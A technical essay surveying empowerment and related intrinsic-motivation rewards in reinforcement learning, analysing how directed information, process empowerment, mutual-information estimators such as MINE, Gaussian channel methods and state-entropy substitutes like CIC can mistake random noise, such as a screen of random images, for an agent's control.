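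In the tree, the agent gets the highest corrected reward by always trying to go right, because the results of that action vary most. Since it never chooses a different action, all 1.37 bits are noise.

### Kwon's experiments

Kwon measured success by the entropy of the final state, which the corrected reward maximises and the original reward does not. In deterministic worlds, all three algorithms quickly reached the maximum. In a random line, a random grid and the random tree, the original algorithm settled below the maximum, and both corrected versions reached it. These results show that the correction does what its equations imply, but not that the agent gained control.

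Another experiment gives a better reason to use the correction. A 15-by-15 grid contained 35 rooms, each move failed 30 per cent of the time, and entering a room ended the episode. The original algorithm failed to reach the distant rooms, while the version with Gaussian mixtures reached all of them. Kwon then added an external reward: 100 for a special room, 1 for any other room and −0.1 for every step. An agent trained on this reward alone, with a bonus for random actions, went to the nearest room, and so did the original algorithm. The corrected version found the best strategy, which is to head for the special room and enter the nearest ordinary room if bad luck puts the special one out of reach.

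This success probably comes from the corrected reward giving full value for reaching a rare state, while the original subtracts the part due to luck. The success does not depend on the definition of empowerment. Under the corrected reward, an agent that first reaches a distant room by luck has more reason to return, and with practice it may learn to get there deliberately. Later methods deliberately reward the entropy of states, partly for this reason.

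All the noise in Kwon's tests moves the agent, however, and the agent can often compensate for it. None of the tests includes noise that the agent only observes. Suppose one of the 35 rooms contained the screen with sixteen images, and the agent could reach every room reliably. To maximise its control, it would visit the rooms equally often, for 5.13 bits. To maximise the entropy of the final state, it would make all 50 possible endings equally likely, for 5.64 bits. It would then spend 32 per cent of its episodes in the screen room, rather than the 3 per cent that maximises control. If every room had such a screen, the extra 4 bits would be the same everywhere and wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, but the entropy would still overstate its control.

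Gregor and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits is similar. If the agent visits all pairs of digits equally often, the final pair of images has an entropy of about 22 nats, of which the agent controls 4.6. Since each digit has roughly the same number of handwritten examples, the agent's preferences would hardly change. But its models would have to learn the probabilities of billions of image pairs, which the original algorithm never has to do.

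### Directed information

When an agent reacts to what it sees, as in the example of actions that copy the screen, ordinary mutual information mixes its influence on the world with the world's influence on it. James Massey's directed information, from 1990, separates the two directions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give his definition, here for actions A and observations O:

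I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the newest observation once the earlier observations are known. Later actions are excluded, so recording a result does not count as causing it. An agent that watches a coin land and notes the result scores 0 bits from actions to observations and 1 bit from observations to actions. The two directions always add up to the ordinary mutual information between the action and observation sequences.

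Capdepuy used this quantity to define closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information over all agents that can respond to what they observe. Every term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, so a coin or screen that the agent merely watches adds nothing. In all six situations in the table above, closed-loop empowerment equals the maximum of the original implicit reward. In general, if the reward's decoder is exact, the chain rule implies that the reward cannot exceed the directed information from actions to states. This is because the reward counts only the information each action gives about the final state, while directed information includes every later state.

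Several recent papers use this definition. Abel and colleagues extend it to arbitrary stretches of time, measuring how an agent's actions during one period affect its observations in another. They condition on the earlier history to remove common causes. The original definition of Klyubin and colleagues counts only the last observation, so Abel and colleagues are not quite right that restricting the agent to fixed plans recovers it. In the lever room, two pulls give 2 bits if the agent reads only the last lamp and 4 bits if it reads both.

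Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop form of empowerment for a person working with a robot, because the person can see what is happening while acting. They show that closed-loop empowerment is at least as large as the versions that use fixed plans or only the final state, and at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

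Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for the directed information from observations to actions, the reverse of the direction empowerment uses. It measures how much the world influences the agent. In their example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end a coin determines whether the light is on, at the other end the mouse does, and the rooms in between mix the two. Empowerment is highest where the mouse controls the light, and plasticity is highest where the coin does.

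Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, trained an agent to maximise plasticity and let it choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random cell. The agent chose the random room. In a smaller test world with two states, the plasticity-maximising policy ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. So maximising a quantity related to empowerment can lead an agent to seek noise if the quantity measures influence in the wrong direction.

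*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still calculates empowerment over fixed sequences of actions, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The calculation does not account for what the agent would observe along the way.

### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted an exact closed-loop quantity that a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm could compute. They chose

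E(s₀) = max I(S_{T+1}; S₁,…,S_T, A₀,…,A_T | s₀)

where the maximum is over policies that can react to every earlier state. Their algorithm alternates between updating the probability of each history given the final state and updating a separate policy for each time step.

The definition includes the intermediate states along with the actions, so it counts some of the noise in the process as influence, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. The definition subtracts only the uncertainty that remains just before the last step. A screen that draws a new image at every step correctly scores 0 bits. If the screen draws one image at the first step and then keeps it, the score over two steps is 4 bits, although the agent has no influence over the image.

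Noise that moves the agent usually has lasting effects. For example, a boat without a rudder might drift one metre left or right at random at each step. Its position after two steps has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and knowing the first step leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The boat's process empowerment is the difference, 0.5 bits, even though nobody can steer it.

The main test, the "Windy Bridge", is a grid with a narrow strip of land on the left, a large open area on the right and a three-step bridge between them. Water on either side of the bridge is fatal, and wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed plans end in the water, so an agent that always moved towards higher empowerment would stay on the left. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge, so an agent following it would reach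 the open area. The two measures were equal without wind, and the gap widened as the wind grew stronger.

In a second test, a simple controller pushed the agent along a hallway towards a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, mixing in movements towards higher empowerment steered the agent around the obstacle, whichever measure was used. When the probability of a random disturbance reached 20 per cent, only process empowerment still worked. On a small racetrack where the controller occasionally pushed the agent off the road, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely at a noise level of 25 per cent, while process empowerment still helped.

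Feedback is probably the main reason for these useful gains, because an agent stays on a bridge by reacting to the wind. But the gap between the two measures also arises because process empowerment includes some of the wind's own effect on the agent's position, and that share can grow with the wind too. Computing directed information or the value of explicit skills on the same grids would show how much of the gap comes from control. All the noise in these tests moved the agent, as it did in Kwon's.

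Tiomkin and colleagues suggest a purer version that would remove the intermediate states from the logarithm but still let the agent react to them. They do not yet have an algorithm for it. If its probabilities come from the agent's closed-loop behaviour, this version would again reward an agent for copying noise. An agent could watch a coin land, copy the result with its next action and earn 1 bit if the coin was still lying there at the end. Directed information gives zero here because it accounts for the agent having already seen the coin, and explicit skills give zero because the program drew the skill before the toss.

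## Estimating from a finite sample, 2018 to 2021

Every zero derived so far for the screen room is an average over exact probabilities. A real agent has only a log of its actions and what followed, and in a short log some images will by chance follow some actions more often than others. An estimator can count these coincidences as control. A noisier screen produces more of them, so a screen that adds no empowerment under the exact definition can still earn the agent a reward.

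### Counting outcomes in a short log

The simplest estimator, the plug-in estimate, puts observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information in place of true probabilities. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its average error. With N observations, the leading term is

bias ≈ (|A| − 1)(|S'| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

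where |A| and |S'| are the numbers of possible actions and outcomes. A sample usually looks less varied than its source, so the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low, by about (K − 1)/2N nats for a variable with K possible values. Mutual information is H(A) + H(S') − H(A,S'). The last term has the most possible values and the largest error, and because it is subtracted, the result is too high.

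For the screen room with sixteen images and 100 observations, the formula gives 3 × 15 / (200 ln 2), or 0.32 bits. An exact calculation with 25 trials of each action gives 0.40 bits. The formula's result is lower because it leaves out smaller terms that matter when 100 observations are spread over 64 combinations of action and image. The table gives the exact averages for several rooms, in bits.

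| Room, with 25 trials of each action | Empowerment | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Four levers, four lamps | 2 | 2 |
| Random screen, 16 images | 0 | 0.40 |
| Random screen, 256 images | 0 | 1.73 |
| Random screen, a million images | 0 | 2.00 |
| Four levers and a million-image screen | 2 | 2.00 |

With a million images, the log almost never contains the same image twice. Each recorded image therefore followed only one action, as it would in a deterministic world, and the estimated noise term is zero. The estimate then equals the entropy of the actions, 2 bits, so the screen scores as well as the levers. The overestimate can be much larger over longer horizons. If an agent tries each of 3,125 five-step sequences once and never sees the same outcome twice, the estimate is 11.6 bits whatever its actions do. The noise also hides working levers, as it does when reachable states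 are counted.

Bâ's remedy is to subtract the formula's value from the estimate, which does not change the estimator's behaviour in large samples. In small samples the formula can be far off. For 256 images it gives 5.5 bits, which is more than the estimate. It also assumes that every outcome can follow every action. In the lever room only four of the sixteen combinations are possible, so the correction takes 0.06 bits from an estimate that was already right. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes a more careful correction, which separately counts the outcomes that can follow each action. The simplest way to do this is to count the outcomes already seen, but in small samples these counts are too low. In the million-image room, this version moves the estimate from 2 bits to 2.02.

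*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found the same problem when measuring how much information the internal regions of a neural network carry about the labels of its inputs. When nearly every input falls in its own region, the estimate approaches the entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything. None of the four standard corrections it tried fixed this. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct outcomes divided by the number of samples. This ratio gives a clear warning in the million-image room, where it is close to 1, but it is only 0.16 in the sixteen-image room, where the estimate is still 0.40 bits too high.

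Computer security researchers have a better test, because they often need to know whether a small measured capacity is a real leak. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha show in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* that if the true information is zero, 2N times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (|A| − 1)(|S'| − 1) degrees of freedom. They applied this test to Mixminion, which reorders emails to hide who is writing to whom. In 1,000 trials with six possible input orders and six possible output orders, the Blahut–Arimoto procedure gave a capacity of 0.023. The bias formula predicts about 0.018 bits from chance alone, and they found no evidence of a leak.

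*Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) uses a simpler check, which randomly reassigns the recorded outcomes to the inputs and estimates the capacity again. In the million-image room, the estimate is 2 bits for both the real and shuffled logs, so it is no evidence of control. Both estimates are also 2 bits when the room has working levers, so the check can expose false control but cannot recover control hidden by the noise.

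The bias shrinks as the agent collects more data, so a plug-in reward acts partly as a novelty bonus. With the sixteen-image screen, the bias would fall to 0.01 bits after a few thousand observations, and the agent would stop favoring the screen. With the million-image screen, this would take about 216 million observations.

### Why errors in the channel raise its capacity

The Blahut–Arimoto procedure finds the exact capacity of any probability table it is given. If the table is estimated from a sample, the computed capacity is on average higher than the true capacity, even if each entry is correct on average. Let W be the true table of p(s'|a), and let Ŵ be an unbiased estimate of it, such as the frequencies from a fixed number of trials of each action.

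For a fixed source p, the mutual information is the average KL divergence between the outcomes of each action and the outcomes overall:

I(p,W) = Σ p(a) KL(W_a ‖ Σ p(b) W_b)

KL divergence is convex in its two arguments taken together, as MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes prove. This means that its value for a mixture of two cases is never above the corresponding mixture of their values. Both arguments here are linear in W, so I(p,W) is convex in W for each fixed source, a result that TU Berlin's *Convexity Properties* also gives. Capacity is the largest of these functions over all sources, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Jensen's inequality then gives

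E[C(Ŵ)] ≥ C(E[Ŵ]) = C(W)

In the lever room the two sides are equal, because one trial of each lever already gives the exact table.

Suppose instead that an agent has two actions and a lamp that lights at random half the time, whichever action the agent takes. If the agent tries each action once, the results differ half the time, and the estimated capacity is then 1 bit. Otherwise it is zero, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits when the true value is zero. With two trials of each action, the average falls to 0.29 bits. Giving both actions equal probability would yield an average of 0.28 bits. The capacity estimate is slightly higher because the procedure chooses the action probabilities that maximize the information calculated from the table, including its sampling errors.

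An agent that compares states adds another maximisation. In the sixteen-image room with 100 observations, the chi-squared law gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.07 bits. If the agent measures 100 of these useless rooms and goes to the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will typically be more than half a bit. This is about the same as the empowerment of a lamp that responds correctly to the agent nine times out of ten, which is 0.53 bits.

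*Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (2024) studies how to use samples to find the channel with the highest capacity. It bounds the error in a slightly restricted form of capacity by how far the estimated output probabilities for any one input can be from the true ones. Enough data for every action in every state therefore removes the selection problem, but an agent exploring a large world rarely has that much.

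### Errors in a learned source

A learned source has the same weakness. In the 2015 method of Mohamed and Rezende, the best source gives a state the value

V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu(a))

where u(a) measures how recognisable each action is. Suppose that every learned score equals the true score plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and variance σ². The average of V then rises by between 0 and βσ²/2.

The lower limit holds because V is convex in the scores. The upper limit uses the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For a Gaussian error ε, the average of exp(βε) is exp(β²σ²/2). This factor is the same for every action, so it comes out of the sum and adds β²σ²/2 to the logarithm. Dividing by β gives the upper limit.

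With β at 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the rise is at most 0.125 nats. If the errors are independent, it is about 0.09 nats with four equally good actions and close to the maximum with thousands of equally good sequences. If every action has the same error, there is no rise. Errors will often be larger in noisy states, because the program needs more data there to learn how recognisable an action is, so the rise can be larger in a noisy state than in a quiet one.

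### Decoders that memorise

In the screen room, a decoder can't score above zero when the score is averaged over all possible transitions, but it can when the score is averaged over only its training data. Suppose a large neural network trains on 100 transitions with a million-image screen until it has memorized which action came before each image. Its average log-probability on those transitions is zero, so the bound B is 2 + 0 = 2 bits.

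The error shows up on new images. If the decoder gives one action a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, it is right a quarter of the time, and its score is 2 + ¼ log₂ 0.97 + ¾ log₂ 0.01, or −2.99 bits. A program that computes the agent's reward from the data the decoder has just trained on would use the training score and miss this drop.

Testing a fixed decoder on held-out transitions, which it was not trained on, removes the bias. The decoder's mistakes are independent of these transitions, so its average score on them is an unbiased estimate of B, which never exceeds the mutual information. The source entropy must be known exactly, as it is when the program sets the source. The estimate can still be biased upward if the program tries several decoders and reports the best held-out score, because that score may be high partly by chance.

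Selecting among states causes the same problem even if every decoder has its own held-out data. For example, if there are 100 screen rooms and the decoder always gives one action a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2, the true value of B is −0.07 bits in each room. But with 25 held-out transitions per room, the highest of the 100 scores averages about +0.16 bits, and an agent that seeks the highest score will go to that room.

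A second set of fresh data from the chosen room would bring the average back to −0.07. An agent that keeps returning to the room collects such data anyway, as long as the program scores each new transition before training on it. Scores that are too low last longer, because an agent has little reason to revisit those rooms. Held-out data can also make real control look worthless. In a room with levers and a million-image screen, a decoder that has memorised the images instead of learning to read the lamps will fail on new data, even though the agent has 2 bits of control.

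### MINE and its use as a reward

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, proposed a general neural estimator called MINE. It doesn't guess the action. A network T gives a score to each pair of action and outcome, and training raises the scores of pairs that occurred together relative to pairs that the program has shuffled. The method rests on a lower bound due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

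I(A;S') ≥ E_joint[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp(T)]

In the lever room, the best network gives a score of ln 4 to a matching lever and lamp and a very low score to a mismatch. A quarter of shuffled pairs match, so the second average is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The bound is therefore ln 4 nats, or 2 bits. In the screen room, the best network gives every pair the same score, so the bound is zero.

MINE replaces both averages with sample averages, then searches for the network that maximizes the result. If the network is flexible enough to give any score to any pair in the sample, and the shuffled average covers every recombination of the recorded actions and outcomes, the maximum equals the plug-in estimate, so MINE has all the errors in the table above. But implementations usually draw only a small batch of shuffled pairs. A network can then give high scores to the real pairs and low scores to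 the shuffled pairs in that batch, so only the range of its scores limits the estimate.

Belghazi and colleagues prove that MINE converges to the true value as the sample grows, if the network is suitable. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes MINE as a lower bound in the limit of large samples. It also explains that, with a finite sample, a richer network can represent the best scores more accurately but needs more data to avoid fitting chance patterns.

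Testing a fixed network on fresh data restores part of the guarantee. In the screen room, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and the logarithm of an average of exp(T) is never below the average of T, so the estimate cannot be positive on average. Where the agent has real control, the estimate can still be much too high. In the lever room, a batch of four shuffled pairs has a 32 per cent chance of containing no match. In such a batch, if a mismatch scores −10, the estimate is about 11.4 nats, while the true value is 1.39.

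Later studies found this kind of instability more generally. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* proves that the variance of estimators like MINE can grow exponentially with the true information. It also finds that existing estimators break basic rules. One of these is that the information in independent pairs should add up, so an independent screen should add nothing to the estimate for a lever. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) calls existing sample-based estimators "brittle".

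Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, used MINE's estimate as a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where an agent must take many correct steps before it scores. The program compressed each game image to 64 numbers, learned to predict the next 64 from the current 64 and the action, and used these predictions as the shuffled outcomes. An agent with the added reward regularly left the first room and scored points, while one trained on the game score alone scored no points.

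The reward helped exploration in one game, but Kumar reports only game scores, which don't show whether the reward measured empowerment accurately. The method also has no separate source distribution, so the reward depends on the agent's current policy. Kumar regards this omission as an advantage because it simplifies the algorithm. The experiment included no random screen and no comparison with another exploration reward, so the benefit could have come partly from estimation errors in unfamiliar places.

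More recent work focuses on when to stop training. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) found that on a finite dataset the estimate on training data keeps rising, while the estimate on test data rises and then collapses. With 500-dimensional data generated from only ten underlying variables, good estimates were possible if training stopped at the right time. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) uses a rule from the same line of work, which stops training where the test estimate peaks but reports the training estimate from that moment. This can help recover information that the test estimate misses. The risk for an agent in front of a screen is that the test estimate could peak by chance after the network has begun to memorise, and the reported value would then be positive.

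### How much information a sample can certify

Belghazi and colleagues had also claimed that the amount of data MINE needs grows only moderately with the required accuracy. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) found an error in the proof of this claim. The proof applied a standard inequality for bounded variables to exp(T) but used the range of T, which is exponentially smaller. McAllester and Stratos then proved a limit that applies to every estimator.

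Their theorem concerns distribution-free, high-confidence lower bounds. Suppose a method takes N independent pairs and returns a number B. Suppose also that for every possible distribution of the pairs, B is at or below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the method will with a probability of at least 96 per cent return

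B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so any guaranteed minimum for mutual information is also a guaranteed minimum for entropy. The proof starts with a distribution that has an enormous number of outcomes, keeps the most likely ones, and replaces the rest with a limited number of equally likely outcomes. If that number is a large enough multiple of N², a sample of size N will rarely contain any of the rare outcomes twice under either distribution. The pattern of repeats therefore looks the same, but the new distribution's entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method whose guarantees are reliable for the new distribution therefore cannot guarantee a higher value for the original.

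*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) summarises the limit as a need for exp(I) samples to certify I nats. The theorem for mutual information requires only about exp((I − 5)/2), so 100 samples can certify at most 14.2 nats, or 20.5 bits. Four actions give at most 2 bits over one step, and five actions give at most 11.6 bits over five steps. The limit therefore does not explain why estimators fail in small worlds such as these rooms, though it does matter for long horizons and very large sets of skills.

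The theorem also does not rule out accurate estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator of this kind. It trains one model to predict the outcome without the other variable and a second to predict it from that variable, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. They tested it on correlated Gaussian variables, using 128 samples at each training step. The table gives the results in nats. The contrastive method is trained to identify each item's true partner within a batch of 128, so its estimate cannot exceed ln 128, or 4.85 nats.

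| True information | MINE | Contrastive method | Difference of two model losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the true answer. The difference method can also err in either direction, because it subtracts one loss from another and each loss is an upper bound on an entropy. For shuffled pairs of news articles, where the answer should be zero, it gave −2.38 bits. That error is small compared with the 120 bits it found for related articles, but larger than the lever room's total value. An agent in front of a screen would earn a false reward whenever the model that ignores its action was slightly worse at predicting images than the model that uses it.

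The condition that the bound must hold for every distribution matters especially for empowerment, because the program usually has access to the source distribution. The impostor argument assumes that neither variable's entropy is known. If the source entropy H(A) is known, a held-out decoder can certify far more mutual information than the theorem seems to allow.

Suppose a program draws sequences of 100 binary actions with equal probability, so that H(A) is 100 bits. A decoder, trained on other data, correctly identifies the whole sequence from the outcome in each of 1,000 held-out trials. If the decoder always reserves half of its probability for a uniform guess, its scores cannot fall below −101 bits, so a standard inequality for averages of bounded variables gives a lower bound of about 94 bits with 99 per cent confidence. The general theorem would allow a bound of only 27 bits from the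 same number of samples. Its limit therefore doesn't apply to action decoders of the kind that Mohamed and Rezende used, as long as the distribution of actions is known and the decoder is tested on fresh data.

### A Gaussian channel learned from samples

*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) nevertheless cites this limit as a reason to avoid estimating mutual information from samples. Their 2020 paper with Kevin Lu adds that variational bounds on empowerment need too much data, are often unstable in training and may be biased. A typical variational method has to train a source, a decoder and a behaviour policy together. Their alternative, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment, needs only a model of the world and a policy.

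The model uses one neural network to compress each observation into a short vector z, and another to compress a whole sequence of actions into a vector b. A third network looks at the starting vector and produces a matrix G, which predicts the final vector:

z' = G(z)b + noise

Training minimises two squared errors, one for reconstructing the original observations and actions from their compressed forms, and one for predicting z'. The program then computes the capacity of the Gaussian channel from G, using the division of power among channels described earlier, and rewards the agent with the result. (Both papers, like the 2012 one, leave out the square on the gains.)

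In addition to the ball and pendulum, the 2020 experiments tested a simulated one-legged robot. With a horizon of 64 steps, the method kept the robot standing, while random actions made it fall. In another test, a ball had to reach a goal through either a short, narrow tunnel or a longer route through a wider one. As the weight on empowerment increased, the agent shifted to the wider tunnel. Relative to its size, the new method's average estimate also varied less across ten training runs than those of competing methods. This supports the claim that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate, since an estimator could give the same wrong number every time.

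In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues call their method "an unbiased estimator of empowerment". It would be unbiased only if the Gaussian model, including its noise, were correct and G were exact. The program never measures the noise. The 2019 paper sets the noise variance to 1 in every direction, and the capacity formula in the later paper assumes the same.

With unlimited data, the method does give a random screen no value. Images that do not depend on the actions cannot improve the predictions, so the best G is zero, and so is the estimate. The assumed noise variance causes errors when the agent has some control. In the earlier comparison of two states, the quiet one (action variance 1, noise variance 0.01) had 3.33 bits of empowerment and the noisy one (action variance 4, noise variance 64) had 0.04. If the program assumes a noise variance of 1 in both, it estimates 0.50 bits for the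 quiet state and 1.16 for the noisy one, so the agent goes to the noisy one.

The estimate also depends on the scale of the compressed vectors. If the first network multiplies z by 10 and the network that reconstructs the images divides by 10, the images and the agent's control stay the same. But G grows tenfold while the assumed noise stays at 1, so an estimate of 0.50 bits becomes 3.33. Minimising the prediction error tends to shrink z, which lowers the estimate. The 2019 version regularises the compressed vectors, and the later one leaves the observations uncompressed in the simple control problems, but neither step sets the assumed noise to the real noise.

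Finite samples add a further bias in favour of noise, even though computing the capacity from G requires no sampling. Suppose a single number on a screen varies with a variance of 100, the agent's actions have a variance of 1, and the two are independent. A least-squares fit to 100 observations gives a slope with a mean of zero and a variance of about 100/100 = 1. Capacity depends on the square of the slope, so errors in either direction raise the estimate. With an assumed noise variance of 1, the average estimate is 0.39 bits, against a true value of zero. With 10,000 observations, it falls to about 0.007 bits.

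Compressing the actions can also inflate the estimate. If the outcome depends on both a and a², the network can make each a coordinate of b, which solves the earlier problem of a linear model missing an effect. But the capacity formula then assumes that the agent can vary the two coordinates independently, although choosing a also fixes a².

None of the published experiments included random observations, so they don't show how the estimator responds to a screen that produces them. The error in the noise level, at least, can be corrected by measuring the unpredicted variation separately in each state, as Salge and colleagues did in 2013. With a learned model, the variation could be measured from prediction errors on held-out data. Stretching z would then stretch the measured noise too, leaving the estimate unchanged.

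## State entropy and state change as substitutes, 2018 to 2026

While some researchers looked for better estimates of mutual information, others concluded that it was the wrong reward for an agent that has to explore. They replaced it with quantities that are easier to compute, such as the variety of states an agent visits or the distance it travels. Most of these substitutes leave out the term that subtracts noise, so some of them reward an agent for watching a screen that shows random images.

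### The case for coverage

Much of the dissatisfaction concerned DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a 2018 method by Eysenbach and colleagues. Like Gregor and colleagues' explicit-skill method, it rewards an agent when a decoder can identify the skill in use, but it checks at every step rather than only at the end. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, DIAYN learned to hold different postures without going anywhere.

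Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, attribute the small movements of learned skills to the mutual-information objective. Mutual information stays the same when the states are stretched, shrunk or reversibly relabelled. If sixteen skills produce sixteen slightly different leg angles, a perfect decoder identifies the skill every time, so the mutual information is 4 bits. Sixteen skills that carry the robot to sixteen distant places also give 4 bits. Small movements are easier to learn, so training tends to settle on them.

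*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. In one set of four skills, each skill stays in one maze cell. In another set, each skill splits its time equally between two cells of its own. The mutual information is 2 bits for both sets, although the second covers twice as many cells.

Going from one cell per skill to two raises H(S) from 2 to 3 bits and H(S|Z) from 0 to 1 bit, so the mutual information stays at 2 bits. Putting a display of random coin tosses next to the four levers would have the same effect. Mutual information doesn't increase with variety within a skill, whether that variety comes from the agent walking about or from a coin. A reward based only on how often each state occurs has to count both kinds of variety.

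The complaint also applies more strongly to these implementations than to empowerment itself. With sixteen skills the reward cannot exceed 4 bits, so a robot that has mastered sixteen postures cannot increase its reward by learning to walk. Channel capacity is not limited by a chosen number of skills, and it is higher for a robot that can walk as well as pose. Mutual information also depends on distance when the sensors are imperfect. If a joint sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, two postures 2 degrees apart give about 0.49 bits, and two postures 20 degrees apart give 1 bit. The tiniest difference is enough to distinguish two postures only in a simulator with perfect sensors, where most of this research takes place.

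### The substitutes in the two rooms

To compare the substitutes, suppose each lamp is a pixel with a value of 0 or 1, and the sixteen images are all the patterns that four such pixels can make. The agent pulls levers at random. For the last row of the table, it has four skills, one per lever, and starts with everything dark.

| Reward | Formula | Lever room | Screen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact empowerment, bits | max I(A;S') | 2 | 0 |
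| Entropy of visited states, bits | H(S) | 2 | 4 |
| Spread of end states | total variance of S' | 0.75 | 1 |
| Distance between successive states | E‖s' − s‖ | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Distance in the direction of the skill | E[(φ(s') − φ(s))·z] | 0.75 | 0 |

Only the last substitute, which the skill methods LSD, CSD and METRA use, gives the screen room nothing.

### Entropy of visited states

A reward for state entropy omits H(S'|A), as C-STEP does and as Kwon's corrected reward does in effect. An agent that can enter either room would maximise state entropy by making all twenty states equally likely, which means spending 80 per cent of its time in front of the screen. It would spend 20 per cent of its time there if it maximised its control.

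With continuous states, a program cannot count how often each one occurs. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, use a particle estimate, which compares each new state with the most similar ones in memory:

r(s) ∝ (1/k) Σ log ‖h − hᵢ‖

Here h is a vector representing the state, and the hᵢ are its k nearest neighbours. An unfamiliar state has distant neighbours and earns a high reward, which falls as the memory fills up.

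The typical gap between neighbours among N random points in D dimensions shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), so it shrinks very slowly for noise with many dimensions. Ten times as many memories make the gap ten times smaller along a corridor, but only about 2 per cent smaller for static with 100 independent pixels, so the agent's incentive to explore the corridor fades long before its incentive to watch the static.

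A coverage reward can, in principle, ignore noise. Le Tolguenec and colleagues direct each skill towards states that earlier policies seldom reached, using the ratio p(s|s₀,z)/p(s), which compares how likely a state is under one skill with how common it is overall. If the state includes an independent random image, the image's probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so with exact ratios a new image adds no reward. But the method learns the ratios from samples, so chance patterns in the images can still affect them.

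### Which entropy drives CIC

CIC, short for Contrastive Intrinsic Control, appears to keep both halves of mutual information. Laskin and colleagues start from

I(τ;z) = H(τ) − H(τ|z)

where τ is a pair of successive states. They prefer this form because decoder methods maximise the variety of skills, which does not guarantee a variety of states when there are far fewer skills than states. They estimate H(τ) from nearest neighbours and use a contrastive network, which learns to match each pair of states with the skill that produced it, for the other term.

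If both estimates were exact, the entropy of the screen would cancel. But the contrastive expression is

E[f(τ,z) − log (1/N) Σ exp f(τⱼ,z)]

where f scores how well a pair of states matches a skill and the sum runs over a batch of N pairs. Laskin and colleagues introduce this expression as a lower bound on the whole mutual information, and then use it in place of −H(τ|z). Adding H(τ) to it gives H + I, which counts the entropy twice. Taking one state at a time, with an ideal network and a large batch, the lever room would score 2 + 2 = 4 bits and the screen room 4 + 0 = 4 bits. Any larger screen would beat the levers. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) prints this sum as a lower bound on mutual information, although in the lever room it is twice the true value.

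The CIC paper is inconsistent about whether the agent's reward is the sum of the entropy and contrastive terms. A figure caption says the two are added, but the main text uses entropy alone because it did best in a comparison of four rewards. Across eight tasks, entropy alone averaged 0.78, and entropy plus the contrastive term averaged 0.62. Another variant, which added a measure of the network's uncertainty, reached 0.77, so there is little evidence that entropy alone is better than every alternative. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the contrastive loss trains the representation and nearest-neighbour distances supply the reward.

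In that version, H drives the reward, and resistance to noise depends entirely on the representation. The contrastive loss encourages the network to represent whatever identifies the skill, and random images do not identify it. A network that ignored these images completely would give every moment in front of the screen the same vector, and the agent would soon earn little reward there. But the loss compares only the directions of vectors, not their lengths. If the program measures nearest-neighbour distances before it normalises the vectors, their lengths could vary with the image without increasing the loss, and the agent would earn reward from random images.

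The representation clearly matters. In a small test with a simulated quadruped, the agent's behaviour collapsed both without contrastive training and when the contrastive term was the only reward. On a benchmark of twelve tasks with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robot arm, CIC scored 79 per cent higher than the next-best skill method and 18 per cent higher than the next-best method of any kind. These tests measure exploration and later learning, but they cannot show whether the representation filters out movement the robot doesn't cause, such as changing images on a screen, because the robot causes nearly all the movement in the benchmark.

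### Spread, and what it would mean for an assistant

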